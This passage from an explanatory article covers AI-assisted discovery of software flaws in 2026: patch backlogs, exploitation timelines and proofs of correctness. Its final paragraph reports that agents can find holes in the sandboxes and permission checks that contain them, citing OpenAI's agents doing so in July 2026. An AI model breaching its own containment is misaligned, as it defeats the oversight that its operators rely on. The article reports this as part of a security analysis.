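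Dykstra adds that managers designed meetings, sign-offs and audits for the pace of human work, and agents produce far more work than these can handle. People also say when they are unsure, and colleagues learn to notice their hesitation, but current models write about as fluently whether or not they have good grounds for their claims. Dykstra doesn't conclude that people are safe, since employees can betray their employer or go along with one another's mistakes.

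### AI that searches for flaws

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in reported flaws in 2026 to AI. Large vendors have found many of the flaws themselves. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that an update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself.

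Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, according to The Stack (2026). In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). In November it fixed fewer, but still more than 1,000.

Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them, particularly in open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic's ledger shows where the work piles up. The figures are for November 2, 2026:

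| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside review. Of the findings the firms did review, 94.2 percent were real flaws, so the unreviewed candidates probably include many more. Only about one reported flaw in eight had a patch. That share may rise as maintainers work through the reports, but "patched" means only that a fix exists, and users may not have installed it.

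The ledger's figures also call for some caution. When VulnCheck reviewed an earlier version, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger beneath it listed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

The unpatched flaws matter because someone else can find them. VulnCheck notes that several researchers using AI sometimes report the same flaw, and an attacker with a similar model could find it too. Maintainers also spend time on useless reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, closed its bug-reward programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. FIRST considers human capacity the main bottleneck, since people still have to verify flaws and coordinate repairs.

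Well-maintained programs may eventually have few flaws left to find. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search its Firefox browser for bugs, and Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round has left fewer and subtler ones. Yet the newest model, Mythos 5.2, roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of discovery, so Firefox evidently still contained many flaws that the earlier models had missed. Coding assistants also add new flaws by producing many small, short-lived applications, and these flaws never reach a public catalogue.

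### Who is ahead?

Attackers are exploiting flaws faster, according to two security companies. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future says the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies evidently measure different things.

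Some attacks begin much sooner. VulnCheck published details of flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded an attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the details appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March. The controller is inherently vulnerable by Lohn and Hoffman's definition, although it contains no learned model.

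So far, the extra flaws have not led to a matching increase in attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for other flaws. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about as many as before. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, concludes that frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

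Researchers and vendors publish the flaws they find with AI, but this evidence misses the ones that criminals find and keep secret. If attackers were using AI to find many flaws before anyone else, a larger share of exploited flaws should show signs of attack on or before the day of publication. That share fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026, which supports Garrity's view, but only for detected attacks. The figures also predate the autumn's stronger models, and VulnCheck has measured even shorter times to exploitation since the summer.

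Software is easiest to defend when one company can find a flaw, fix it and quickly update its users' software, as Google can with Chrome, and attackers do best against equipment that nobody updates. AI could therefore make well-maintained software safer and neglected software more dangerous, and an average over both would hide the difference.

### Proofs and a moving yardstick

AI may also help programmers prove that software is correct, which would do more than finding its flaws one at a time. In *AutoVerus*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used language models to write proofs for 150 small tasks in Rust, and a proof checker accepted proofs for more than 90 percent of them. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The tasks were tiny compared with an operating system, but the models were from 2024, and later ones may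 handle larger tasks. If AI greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, many more projects could have the kind of assurance that took the seL4 team 20 person-years.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. People can write an exact specification for a payment limit or a buffer, but not for a language model. Better proofs would therefore widen the gap between ordinary software and learned models, even if the models also became harder to deceive.

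The comparison therefore depends on when it is made. In late 2026, ordinary software has more known flaws than ever, and many have no patch. After a few years of repairs, the best-maintained programs could be much safer than they were before AI began searching them for flaws. Comparing AI systems with the software of 2025 would then make them look safer, relative to ordinary software, than they are.

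The change also affects agents, because the sandboxes and permission checks that contain them are ordinary software. An attacker's model, or the agent itself, may find a hole in them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Developers can use the same abilities to look for holes before release. They also have a much better chance of proving a small permission checker correct than of proving anything comparable about the model it contains.
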